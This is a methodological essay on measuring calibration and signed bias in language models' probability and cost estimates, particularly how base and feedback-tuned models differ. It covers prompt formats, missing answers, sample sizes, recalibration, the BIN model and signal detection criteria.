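Cruz and colleagues tested eight pairs of base and tuned models, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. On multiple-choice questions, the base models were too uncertain, with token probabilities clustered around 50%, and the tuned models were overconfident, with many probabilities near 0 or 1. For Llama 3 70B on the income task, average confidence was 7 points below accuracy in the base version and 22 points above it in the tuned version. The contrast remained when the prompt gave only a person's race and place of birth, which aren't enough to predict income well.

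When the prompt asked for a number, calibration improved for eight of the nine tuned models on the income task. Base models now tended to be more overconfident than tuned ones, which reversed the pattern. The table gives the expected calibration error of each pair on that task.

| Model | Multiple choice, base | Multiple choice, tuned | Written number, base | Written number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
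| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The evidence is weaker for the claim, also in the paper's summary, that tuning improves the calibration of written numbers. The tuned version had the lower error in only four of the eight pairs on income, and in five or six on the employment, moving and travel tasks. The study clearly shows that tuned models do better when they write a number than when they choose a letter, but this doesn't compare them with untuned models.

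A model can have low calibration error without skill, as happened on the moving task. The tuned Gemma 2B had a calibration error of 0.73 on multiple choice and only 0.02 with written numbers, but the written numbers were no better than chance at telling people who had moved from people who hadn't.

Most of these results concern confidence rather than whether estimates are too high or too low. The tuned Gemma models are an exception because their error on the income task had a clear direction. They assigned a high token probability to earning more than $50,000 for practically everyone, although only about 37% did. The error shrank by about half when the same models wrote their estimates as numbers, so it would be rash to call it optimism.

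Newer work mostly confirms that tuning can harm measured calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, across six pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% but also raised ECE by 13.1%. The advantage of written numbers is less general. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tests seven models on exam questions. Written and token confidence were about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages written confidence was worse, with an ECE of 0.56 against 0.43 for token confidence.

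Token probabilities also depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five tuned models had given to questions from four datasets and measured the probability of the same answers after different prompts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The models were underconfident in 18 of 20 model-dataset combinations by the first measure and overconfident in all 20 by the second. These three newer studies measure a model's confidence in its own answers, not the chance of an event, but they give good reason to distrust a result that appears under only one way of measuring.

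The written number is probably the better main measure for a study of feedback training, because raters and users see it. Token probabilities are also worth reporting. If tuning lowers risk estimates on both measures, it is more likely to have changed the model's judgment than if only one changes.

### Questioning a base model fairly

Given a direct question, a base model may add more questions, as on an exam paper. It works better to give the model an unfinished statement, such as "The surveyor put the chance that the roof would need replacing within five years at". The model then continues as the document's writer might, so the number would be different if the document were a salesman's brochure.

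A common compromise is to give each model the format that suits it. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), base models completed a statement, while tuned models answered a direct question inside their chat template, the markup that separates the user's words from the model's. The format then changes along with the training, so a difference between the models' answers could come from either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separates the two effects and reports that the chat template added 2.7% to expected calibration error (ECE) beyond the effect of tuning. A study of estimates can separate them by questioning the tuned model twice, once with exactly the base model's text and once in chat form. The difference between the two answers measures the effect of the format.

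Lettered choices can also disadvantage small base models. *OLMES*, a standard for evaluating language models (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), provides a completion format for smaller base models and uses the lettered format for larger ones. Some of the small base models in folktexts may have stayed near 50% because they could not use the letters properly. That can't explain the results for Llama 3 70B, whose base version ranked people by income as well as the tuned version did.

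Worked examples (a few solved questions placed before the real one) show a base model what form the answer should take. Both models should get the same examples, but the same text may not affect them in the same way. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B answered 88% of easy science questions correctly without examples. With two examples written into the question, accuracy fell to between 37% and 78%, depending on the wording. With the same two examples as earlier turns of a chat, it was slightly above 89%. The tuned model should therefore be tested with the examples in both forms.

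The numbers in the examples can also distort the comparison. If both examples end in 10%, a base model may continue the pattern, and a tuned model that doesn't will appear to give higher estimates. It is safer to draw several sets of examples at random, with answers spread over the whole range, and check how much the estimates differ between sets.

### Missing answers and answers of 50%

Base models often fail to produce a usable number. Kim and Kang asked base versions of their five models for a guess and a probability on 3,972 questions. They could use 97% of the answers from one model, but only 12% from another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that models often miss the required format even when given worked examples, and that evaluations then count the answer as wrong. Researchers who need an estimate have no similar default to fill in, so they usually drop the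 answer.

Leaving refusals out of the average can create an apparent shift where none exists. Suppose a base model gives an average risk of 20% on 80 ordinary questions and 60% on 20 alarming ones, or 28% overall. The tuned model has the same estimates but refuses to answer the alarming questions, so its average is 20%, and training seems to have lowered the estimates by 8 percentage points. Using only questions that both models answered would remove this false shift, but it would also remove every alarming question from the study.

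A more cautious method is to calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. If the tuned model had answered 0% to all 20 alarming questions, its average would be 16%, and if it had answered 100%, the average would be 36%. The data are then compatible with anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 8. The width of this range in points equals the percentage of missing answers, so a study looking for a shift of 3 points needs far fewer than a fifth of its answers to be missing. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgments, applies such extreme assumptions to the 7% of its 84,088 responses that had no readable yes or no. Most of these failures came from two models, one of which gave no usable answer in 28% of its responses. Extreme bounds assume the worst on purpose. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, uses a less pessimistic check.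 It analyzes the data once with unusable answers excluded and again with them replaced by the most common response, and reports results for 48 combinations of this and other choices.

How failures are counted can reverse a comparison. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, the prompt that asked for a written confidence was less accurate than the other prompt in African languages when failures counted as wrong, but slightly more accurate on questions where both prompts produced usable answers.

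Cruz and colleagues avoided many failures by starting the answer with "0.", which almost forced the model to continue with digits. However, this also prevents the model from refusing or answering 100%, and some of the forced numbers may mean little.

A model can also answer 50% because it has no estimate to give. Suppose that a base model does this in three cases out of ten and is otherwise accurate. If the true chance is always 20%, its average answer is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29%. An accurate tuned model gives 20%, so training appears to have made the estimates 9 points more reassuring, when it has only stopped the model from defaulting to 50%. On events with a true chance of 80%, the apparent shift would be 9 points upward, so a balanced set of questions would cancel the effect on average. Researchers shouldn't delete every 50%, because some are real estimates. The control questions can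 help identify those that aren't, since a model that answers 50% when the prompt states a 10% chance is clearly not estimating anything.

### Mean, median or most likely value

For a cost or duration, the question has to specify which number it wants. Suppose that the cost of a repair has the same lognormal shape as the length of the builder's job, with a median of $10,000. With μ for the log of the median and σ for the standard deviation on the log scale, again 0.5, the three usual summaries are:

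| Summary | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | exp(μ + σ²/2) | $11,300 |
| Median | exp(μ) | $10,000 |
| Most likely value | exp(μ − σ²) | $7,800 |

If a model reports the most likely value and a researcher compares it with the mean, the estimate will look about 31% too low, even if the model's beliefs about the repair are perfect. The gap grows quickly with uncertainty, and at a standard deviation of 1 the most likely value is 78% below the mean. If the base model tends to write the most typical figure and the tuned model has learned to give averages, their estimates will differ even though both are right.

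Inferring afterwards which summary a forecaster gave, such as the mean or median, is hard. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, develop a method that infers it from a series of forecasts and outcomes. The method has to assume that the forecasts are optimal for some summary, but a study of bias can't assume this, because an unbiased report of the 30th percentile may be the same number as a median that is too low. The method also can't distinguish a mean from a median when the distributions are symmetric, though the difference doesn't matter in that case.

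The prompt should define the summary statistic it asks for in plain words, for instance "the cost that the job is equally likely to exceed or fall below". The median is a good default because about half of the outcomes should then lie above the estimates, whatever the shape of the distribution. Budgets require the mean, since a client who sets aside the median for each of 100 such repairs will have $1,000,000 for work with an expected cost of about $1,130,000. Renda and colleagues tried one prompt that asks for five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, which show both the median and the uncertainty around it. Another asks for the parameters of a distribution, and has to warn the model that writing μ = 30 for a $30 item, instead of ln(30), implies a median of $10 trillion.

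### Wording, repetition and settings

A model's estimate can change when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, and repeating one prompt doesn't average this out. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, split the variation in a model's answers into variation between paraphrases and variation within each one. The variance of an average estimate is B/m + W/(mk), where B is the variance between paraphrases, W is the variance within them, m is the number of paraphrases and k is the number of samples from each. If the standard deviations are 6 points between paraphrases and 8 within them, twelve samples from one prompt leave a standard error of 6.4 points, six paraphrases with two samples each leave 3.4, and twelve paraphrases with one sample each leave 2.9. Two samples per paraphrase may still be the better choice, because you can't separate the two kinds of variation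 with only one sample from each. Extra paraphrases don't make up for having too few questions.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, affects the noise in the estimates and possibly their average. At temperature 0 the model gives roughly its most probable answer every time. If its answers about the repair followed the lognormal distribution above, they would average $11,300 at temperature 1 but could all be close to $7,800 at temperature 0. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tried ten temperatures and found that higher ones made the chosen phrases much less consistent and slightly better calibrated. Renda and colleagues varied temperature, reasoning effort and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) on two models and found no important effect on the quality of estimates. However, they tested overall performance and not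 the difference between training stages.

Reasoning is harder to match because many tuned models write out long reasoning before they answer, and base models usually don't. Switching reasoning off gives the closest comparison, and a second run with it on shows what users would get. Some chat templates insert a default system prompt, and Kim and Kang found one with the date left blank. Every prompt should state the date, because a model can't sensibly estimate how far away a deadline is without it.

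Researchers should decide all of this before they collect any estimates. Otherwise they could try several readings or exclusion rules and keep the one that shows a shift. The choices below are reasonable defaults.

| What to fix | Reasonable default |
|---|---|
| Source of questions | Deadlines that passed after the tuned model's release, or unpublished records |
| Balance | Equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, and of likely and unlikely ones |
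| Controls | One question in ten states the probability |
| Prediction | Whether estimates should rise or fall, for each kind of question |
| Reading of probabilities | Written number first, token probabilities second, with the full prompt for each |
| Summary of quantities | Median, plus the 10th and 90th percentiles, with units |
| Format | The same completion text for both models, and a chat version for the tuned one |
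| Worked examples | Several random sets, with answers across the whole range |
| Sampling | Six paraphrases, two samples each, temperature 1 |
| Reasoning and system prompt | Reasoning off, then on; identical instructions and date |
| Missing answers | A rule for reading numbers, a limit on retries, and bounds for what remains |
| Answers of exactly 50% | Kept, counted for each model, and compared with the controls |

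A trial run on a few dozen questions outside the main study can show whether the base model produces enough readable numbers. If it doesn't, researchers can revise the prompts before anyone has seen the main study's results.

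## Measuring signed error when the outcome is known

Once the outcomes are known, a researcher can calculate the signed error of each estimate and average the errors. A nonzero average isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because chance will produce one in any finite set of questions. The average is easier to interpret for costs and durations than for probabilities, where noise alone can push it in one direction.

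### Costs and durations

Suppose that a model estimates the cost of 50 finished repair jobs, five times each. For each answer the researcher takes the log of the estimate divided by the actual cost, and the 250 log ratios average 0.30. Since exp(0.30) is about 1.35, the estimates are typically 35% too high. Each log ratio has three parts:

ln(estimate/actual) = average bias + question-specific error + run-to-run noise

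The question-specific error is the same in all five answers about a job. Part of it comes from luck, such as a burst pipe behind a wall, and part from information the model lacks, perhaps about local wages. Run-to-run noise is the variation among the five answers.

Suppose the question-specific errors have an SD of 0.50 and the noise has an SD of 0.40. The standard error of the average is then √(0.50²/50 + 0.40²/250), or about 0.075. A 95% interval for the bias runs from about 0.15 to 0.45, so the estimates are clearly too high, but the excess could be anywhere from 16% to 57%.

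Asking the same questions more often would hardly narrow the interval, because extra runs shrink only the noise term:

| Questions | Runs per question | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.091 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.075 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.071 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 0.040 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.038 |

Increasing the runs per job from 5 to 100 reduces the standard error by only 6%. Spreading the original 250 answers over 250 jobs nearly halves it, but with one run per job the researcher can't separate the noise from the question-specific errors.

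The two SDs have to be estimated from the answers, which is easy. The variance among the five answers to a question, averaged over all the questions, gives the noise variance, here 0.16. The 50 question averages have a variance of 0.25 + 0.16/5, or 0.282, so subtracting a fifth of the noise variance leaves the question-specific variance of 0.25. The standard error can be calculated without separating the two, by dividing the SD of the question averages by √50.

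Treating the 250 answers as independent observations is a common mistake that would give a standard error of 0.040, little more than half the correct value. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, avoids this by repeatedly resampling whole questions at random, each with all its answers, to estimate uncertainty.

An average bias can also hide large differences between kinds of question. An average of 0.30 could come from estimates that are far too high for roofs and about right for kitchens. Cho and Koshiyama analyzed the directional skew of 767 pairs of answers from sixteen models and attributed 35.3% of the variance to differences between models, 24.2% to the scenario and 3.7% to the subject area, leaving 36.8% unexplained. They conclude that bias is mainly a property of the model. However, shares of variance only describe differences around the overall average,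 so the shares would not show a skew common to all sixteen models.

### The average forecast and the event rate

For probabilities, the simplest check is the average forecast minus the share of forecast events that happened. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give an example of how much this difference can matter in medicine. Researchers tested two models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on two million British patients. The two were almost equally good at ranking people by risk, but NICE Framingham's estimates were too high. At a treatment threshold of 20% risk, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would have selected 110.

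A single event either happens or doesn't, so luck has more influence on these averages than on the log ratios. If events happen 30% of the time, one outcome has an SD of √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.46. Suppose a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 5 points with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of questions it needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 660,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the bias quadruples the number. A bias of 10 points would require only about 165 questions, but a bias of 2 points would require more than 4,100. Extra runs can't replace questions here either, because every run on a question faces the same outcome.

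The calculation assumes that every event has a 30% chance. If half of the events have a 10% chance and half have a 50% chance, and the forecasts reflect the difference, about 530 questions are enough. So 660 is slightly cautious, provided the questions are independent.

Errors on different questions often aren't independent. Ten questions about companies in one country all depend on its economy, and a recession could make all ten forecasts too optimistic, whatever training had done to the model. If questions come in groups of size m and the signed errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the study needs about 1,250 questions instead of 660. With groups of a hundred, it needs about 7,200. Resampling whole groups, as *evalci* does with questions, gives the right uncertainty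 after the data are collected, but the researcher has to know which questions belong together.

### Separating direction from overconfidence

The average forecast can be too low because the forecaster underrates every event, or because the forecaster is overconfident and most of the events are unlikely. Logistic recalibration separates these cases. It fits the equation

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)),

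where p is the stated probability and P the probability that best fits the outcomes. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which applies the method to prediction markets, reads the intercept a as directional bias and the slope b as a measure of whether the prices are too extreme. A negative intercept means that the forecasts are too high, since the fit has to lower them to match the outcomes. A slope below 1 means that the fit has to pull them toward 50%.

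For the five invented forecasters who answered equal numbers of questions with true chances of 30% and 70%, a very large sample would give these results:

| Forecaster | Average signed error (points) | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Too high | +10 | −0.46 | 0.95 |
| Too low | −10 | +0.46 | 0.95 |
| Overconfident | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Noisy | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |

The four faulty forecasters all had an ECE of 10 points. The fit distinguishes most of them, but it can't separate noise from overconfidence, because random variation also makes some forecasts too extreme. If the noise differs from run to run, averaging many runs brings the noisy forecaster's slope back to 1 but leaves the overconfident forecaster's at 0.61.

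Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts blocked coronary arteries in patients with chest pain. At an Austrian hospital, it had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its estimates were both too high and too extreme. An estimated risk of 50% corresponded to a real risk of about 26%.

Researchers calculate the intercept in two ways, and a paper should specify which one it reports. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* distinguishes the two-parameter fit from one that fixes the slope at 1. The fixed-slope intercept measures whether the forecasts are too high or too low on the whole set of questions. If four fifths of the overconfident forecaster's questions had a true chance of 30%, this intercept would be 0.35, which looks like a tendency to underrate events, while the two-parameter intercept would still be 0. But the two-parameter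 intercept describes the error at a forecast of 50%, so it can be misleading when nearly all the forecasts are near 5%. It is best to report both.

Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, so researchers replace them with values such as 0.1% and 99.9%. A single event that happens after a forecast of 0% can then strongly affect the fit, so researchers should choose the replacement values before seeing the data.

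The two parameters can also vary between people, models or kinds of question. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) fits an intercept and slope for each participant in a cell-classification study, using one statistical model that shares information between participants. A researcher could do the same for eight kinds of risk question, which would be more reliable than fitting each small sample separately. A straight line in log-odds can still miss a fault that affects only part of the range. Van Calster and colleagues recommend also plotting a flexible curve, but cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases where the event happened and 200 where it didn't.

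### Inferring a penalty from the errors

If the penalty is a per unit for reporting too low and b per unit for reporting too high, the best report is the a/(a + b) quantile of the forecaster's beliefs. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) work backwards from a series of forecasts and outcomes to find which uneven penalty would make the forecasts optimal.

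In the simplest version, penalties grow in proportion to the error, and the method only requires counting how many estimates were too high. If that share is α, the forecaster acted as if underestimates were penalized α/(1 − α) times as heavily as overestimates of the same size. For example, a builder who overestimated the time needed on 75 of 100 jobs has an α of 0.75, which implies a penalty three times as large for underestimating as for overestimating.

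The result depends on the assumed shape of the penalty. If penalties grow with the square of the error, α is the share of the total absolute error that comes from overestimates. Suppose 60 of a builder's 100 quotes are too long, by 3 weeks on average, and 40 are too short, by 5 weeks on average. Counting the overestimates gives an α of 0.60, so underestimates seem to carry 1.5 times the penalty. With squared penalties, α is 180/380, or 0.47, and overestimates seem to carry a slightly larger penalty.

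A mistaken belief can produce the same errors as an uneven penalty. One builder knows that the median job of a certain kind takes 10 weeks, but quotes 14 because clients resent overruns. Another minds overruns and early finishes equally, but quotes 14 because he wrongly believes that is the median. If both face the lognormal distribution used earlier, both quotes are too long on three quarters of the jobs. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) show in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that standard tests can't distinguish these explanations. A mistaken belief and an uneven penalty can also cancel out, so the forecasts pass the tests even though the forecaster's beliefs are badly wrong.

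We can learn more by using what the forecaster knew at the time. A forecaster with correct beliefs and a fixed penalty should have the same α for every kind of job that can be recognized in advance. If the quotes are too long on 95% of small jobs and 55% of large ones, no single penalty explains both. The J-test formalizes this by measuring how badly the best single α fits several such conditions at once. Lee and Wang explain that with only one condition, some α always fits perfectly, so there is nothing to test. They also warn that the results are sensitive to the choice of conditions, so the conditions are also something to decide in advance.

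Splitting the jobs by how predictable they are would be especially useful for telling the builder who fears overruns from the one who is mistaken. On uncertain jobs, where the SD on the log scale is 0.5, both quote 40% above the true median. On predictable jobs, where the SD is 0.25, the builder who fears overruns adds less but still quotes too high 75% of the time. If the mistaken builder still overrates every job by 40%, those quotes will be too high 91% of the time. The test couldn't tell the builders apart if the mistaken builder's error also grew with uncertainty, but it can rule out a fixed exaggeration.

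*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* covers 108 participants in a survey of professional forecasters, 90 of whom underestimated the growth of US output on average. When errors in both directions were weighted equally, the forecasts of 29 participants were biased at the 5% level. When the analysis allowed uneven penalties, the share of forecasters who failed the test fell to about what chance would produce. The unevenness needed was modest. Most values of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5, and a value of 0.4 means that overestimates of growth count 1.5 times as heavily as underestimates. But some of the series contained only 20 forecasts, and according to the paper, the test could easily miss mistaken beliefs in samples this small.

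For a language model, α is better treated as a summary of the errors than as a finding about training. One would expect a value of 0.75 for project lengths if raters had punished short estimates, but also if the pretraining text had described many projects that ran late.

### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a more ambitious analysis, the BIN model, which divides forecasting error into bias, lack of information and noise. The paper illustrates the model with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters state the chance of two heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should say 25%. One who sees the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. These answers vary with the outcome, so the variation is information. If the forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, the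 answers vary just as much but have no connection with the outcome, so the variation is noise. A forecaster who sees neither toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time would say 36% instead of 25% because of bias.

The BIN model represents each event by a hidden score Z*, drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of this score, Z. The three components are:

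| Component | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, μ | mean of Z − mean of Z* | Above 0 if the reading is too high |
| Information, γ | covariance of Z and Z* | From 0 (none) to 1 (perfect) |
| Noise, δ | variance of Z − γ | Variation unrelated to the outcome |

The forecast is Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ turns a score into a probability using the normal curve. This formula assumes that forecasters don't know their own bias and noise. If they did, they would correct for both, and nobody could recover them from the forecasts.

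"Noise" here includes both variation between runs and misjudgments that a model repeats every time, as long as those misjudgments are unrelated to the outcomes. Satopää and colleagues also count overconfidence as noise and use "bias" only for probabilities that are too high or too low overall.

Noise of this kind averages out of the readings but still shifts the average probability. In the BIN model, the average forecast is Φ((m + μ)/√(1 + δ)), where m is the mean of Z*. For forecasters without special training in a large geopolitical tournament, Satopää and colleagues estimated an m of −0.89, a bias μ of 0.46 and noise δ of 0.91. Events with this m happen 19% of the time. The noise alone would raise the average forecast to 26%, and the bias raises it further to 38%. Subtracting the event rate from the average forecast would therefore give an excess of 19 points, of which about 7 come from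 noise.

This matters for any study of feedback training because most risks people ask about are unlikely. Training that made a model less noisy would lower its average estimate of unlikely risks, even if its bias in the BIN sense didn't change. The effect would largely cancel in a set with equal numbers of likely and unlikely events.

In the tournament, every yes meant a change from the status quo, so a positive bias always meant predicting too much change. Without such a rule, the sign of the bias has no clear meaning. A study of optimism could have yes mean the bad outcome in every question of its main analysis, then repeat the analysis with yes as the good outcome.

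The tournament's organizers gave some forecasters a tutorial in probability, put some into teams, and brought the top 2% together as "superforecasters". For each comparison, Satopää and colleagues calculated how much of the gain in accuracy came from each component. The result depends on the order in which the components are changed, so they averaged over all six orders. Less noise accounted for the largest part of the gain in every case, even for the tutorial, which was originally meant to reduce bias. They estimate that removing all noise would cut the average squared error by about half, and removing all bias would cut it by about a quarter.

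The comparisons of bias use absolute values, which can conceal a change of direction. The estimated bias was +0.22 for trained teams, who predicted slightly too much change, and −0.09 for superforecasters, who possibly predicted slightly too little. Satopää and colleagues report this as a reduction of 0.11, but the signed estimate fell by 0.31. The signed difference is needed to measure whether training pushes estimates up or down.

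### Training a forecaster with five scoring formulas

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, an August 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues, applies the BIN model to language models. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others, 28.5% of which resolved as yes. The model received summaries of news articles from before a cutoff date, reasoned about them and stated a probability. The reward depended only on that probability and the outcome. The training used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

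Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with five reward formulas, keeping the data, number of steps and other settings the same. Besides the Brier score, they used the log rule, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and the spherical rule, which divides that probability, p, by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two rules come from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts more weight on probabilities around 50%. All five rules are proper, so an honest forecaster would give the same answer under each.

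The table shows the results on the test questions, with five answers to each. The last three columns show each component's estimated contribution to the improvement, as a percentage of the starting model's Brier score. A negative number means the component got worse.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | | | |
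| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

Training with the log and Brier rules led to almost the same overall score, but log training reduced noise more and Brier training added more information. Unlike in the human tournament, reduced bias accounted for the largest part of the gain under every rule, though only barely for Beta(8,8).

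Repeated sampling doesn't remove a steady error. For example, taking the median of the starting model's five answers lowered its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, but its ECE fell only from 0.110 to 0.107.

With one training run per rule, some of the differences could be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues therefore ran the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. The ECE of the log-trained models ranged from 0.031 to 0.063, so the 0.043 in the table only roughly indicates the log rule's ECE. The difference in components was more stable, with Brier training again giving more information and log training giving less bias and noise. The comparison still covers only one model and one set of questions, and the trained models also differed in answer length, from about 360 tokens with the spherical rule to 2,700 with Beta(8,8).

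The study's "base" model is the version of GPT-OSS-120B that OpenAI released, which had already gone through post-training. The results therefore show what happened when a finished assistant received further training on real outcomes, with no rater involved, but not how OpenAI's own post-training had changed the estimates.

The study's bias figures are also unsigned. They measure how much closer to zero the bias came, and the direct comparisons between rules use absolute values. The forecasts give some evidence of the direction. Most of the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the starting model and matched the observed frequencies better, so the starting model probably overestimated the chance of these events. Comparing each model's average forecast with the event rate of 28.5% would show the direction directly. Even then, it would show only whether a model overestimates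 or underestimates the chance that events happen. It wouldn't show whether the model is optimistic or pessimistic, because the questions range from ceasefires to inflation figures, and a yes can be good or bad news.

### The threshold for saying yes

People often want a yes or no, for instance on whether a mole needs a doctor's attention. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell such cases apart, called sensitivity, from the amount of evidence the model requires before it says yes, called the criterion. If H is the share of yes answers when yes is right, F is the share when no is right, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

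sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and criterion c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

Suppose one model flags 45% of the moles that need attention and 15% of those that don't, while another flags 85% and 55%. With equal numbers of both kinds of mole, each model is right 65% of the time and has a d′ of 0.91. But the first has a criterion of +0.58 and the second a criterion of −0.58. Accuracy alone would not show that the first model errs toward reassurance and the second toward alarm.

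Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a real pair like this on a benchmark that tests when a model should use a software tool. Google's Gemma-2-9B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples.

Criteria from different benchmarks aren't comparable, because each benchmark has its own mix of easy and hard cases. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote 1,880 questions about physical situations, such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scores each action from −3 to +3 by how much it would improve the situation, and yes is correct for any score above zero. They fitted a curve to how often each model answered yes at each score. The curve's steepness measures sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses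 50% is the criterion. They tested 44 open models and could estimate the criterion well for 21 of them when the models answered without extended reasoning. Of these 21, 18 answered yes less often than the rule warranted.

Some of this reluctance was only a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues separated the choice of word from the judgment by reversing the question and asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. This preference explained nearly all of the reluctance in 4 of the 16 models they tested this way. The other 12 were still reluctant after the researchers accounted for it.

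In the experiment most relevant to feedback training, Dong and colleagues deliberately moved the criterion. They added a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations that made it readier to say yes, then trained an unaltered copy to imitate the altered model. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the crossing point moved from +2.3 to −2.1, with no significant change in sensitivity. Three other models moved in the same direction, by smaller amounts or from a more reluctant starting point. Training can therefore shift a model's answers one way without making it noticeably better or worse at telling cases apart. Much of the shift was toward the word "yes", but on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, the models also became readier to act. Because the researchers chose the direction of the shift, the result does not show that preference training causes one.

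A model's criterion on the physical questions did not consistently predict its criterion on the four other benchmarks, with correlations near zero on three of them. A general test of caution is therefore a poor substitute for questions about the particular risks that matter.

Criteria measured before and after training may not be on the same scale. The formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence varies equally in both kinds of case. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which studies how well models can tell their correct answers from their incorrect ones, found unequal variation in every model it tested. The ratio of the two spreads, which is 1 when they are equal, was 0.52 to 0.63 for instruction-tuned models and 0.77 to 0.87 for the base model. A change in this ratio could look like a change in the criterion, and graded answers such as "probably" and "certainly" help to separate the two.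 Token probabilities have a similar problem. In Laubrock's experiments with German texts, the log-odds for texts of the same class had SDs of 0.21 to 0.53 in base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in post-trained ones. A shift of one unit is therefore large for a base model but may be small for a post-trained one, so it makes sense to report shifts relative to the SD as well as in log-odds.

Like any recommendation, a yes or no also reflects the costs of a mistake, so the researcher has to ask for the probability too.

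## Testing for bias when the answer is unknown

Measuring signed error requires known outcomes, but many questions are not resolved for years, if ever. For example, nobody will ever learn whether a student in an invented story passes an exam. Even without an outcome, we can tell that some estimates can't all be right. If a model gives the student a 70% chance of passing and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance of not passing, the two add up to 115%, so at least one of them is wrong. Coherence checks look for such contradictions. They are appealing for studying feedback training because they need no outcomes, but they reveal less about the direction of a bias than some of their users suppose.

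The simplest of these checks is an inverted pair, such as the student's two estimates. The two questions should go in separate conversations, because a model that can see its first answer can subtract it from 100. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests models with separate conversations and with a single one, and treats coherence within a single conversation as the weaker requirement.

### The OptimismBench results

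For OptimismBench, which appeared in July 2026, Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about study, business, work projects, public policy, health habits and everyday life. None of them states how often such things succeed, and reasonable estimates should lie between 20% and 80%. In one scenario, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. The model estimates the chance that the student passes and, separately, the chance that the student doesn't. Most models answered each question ten times, and the rest five times. The score for a pair is

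Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

and Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average Skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

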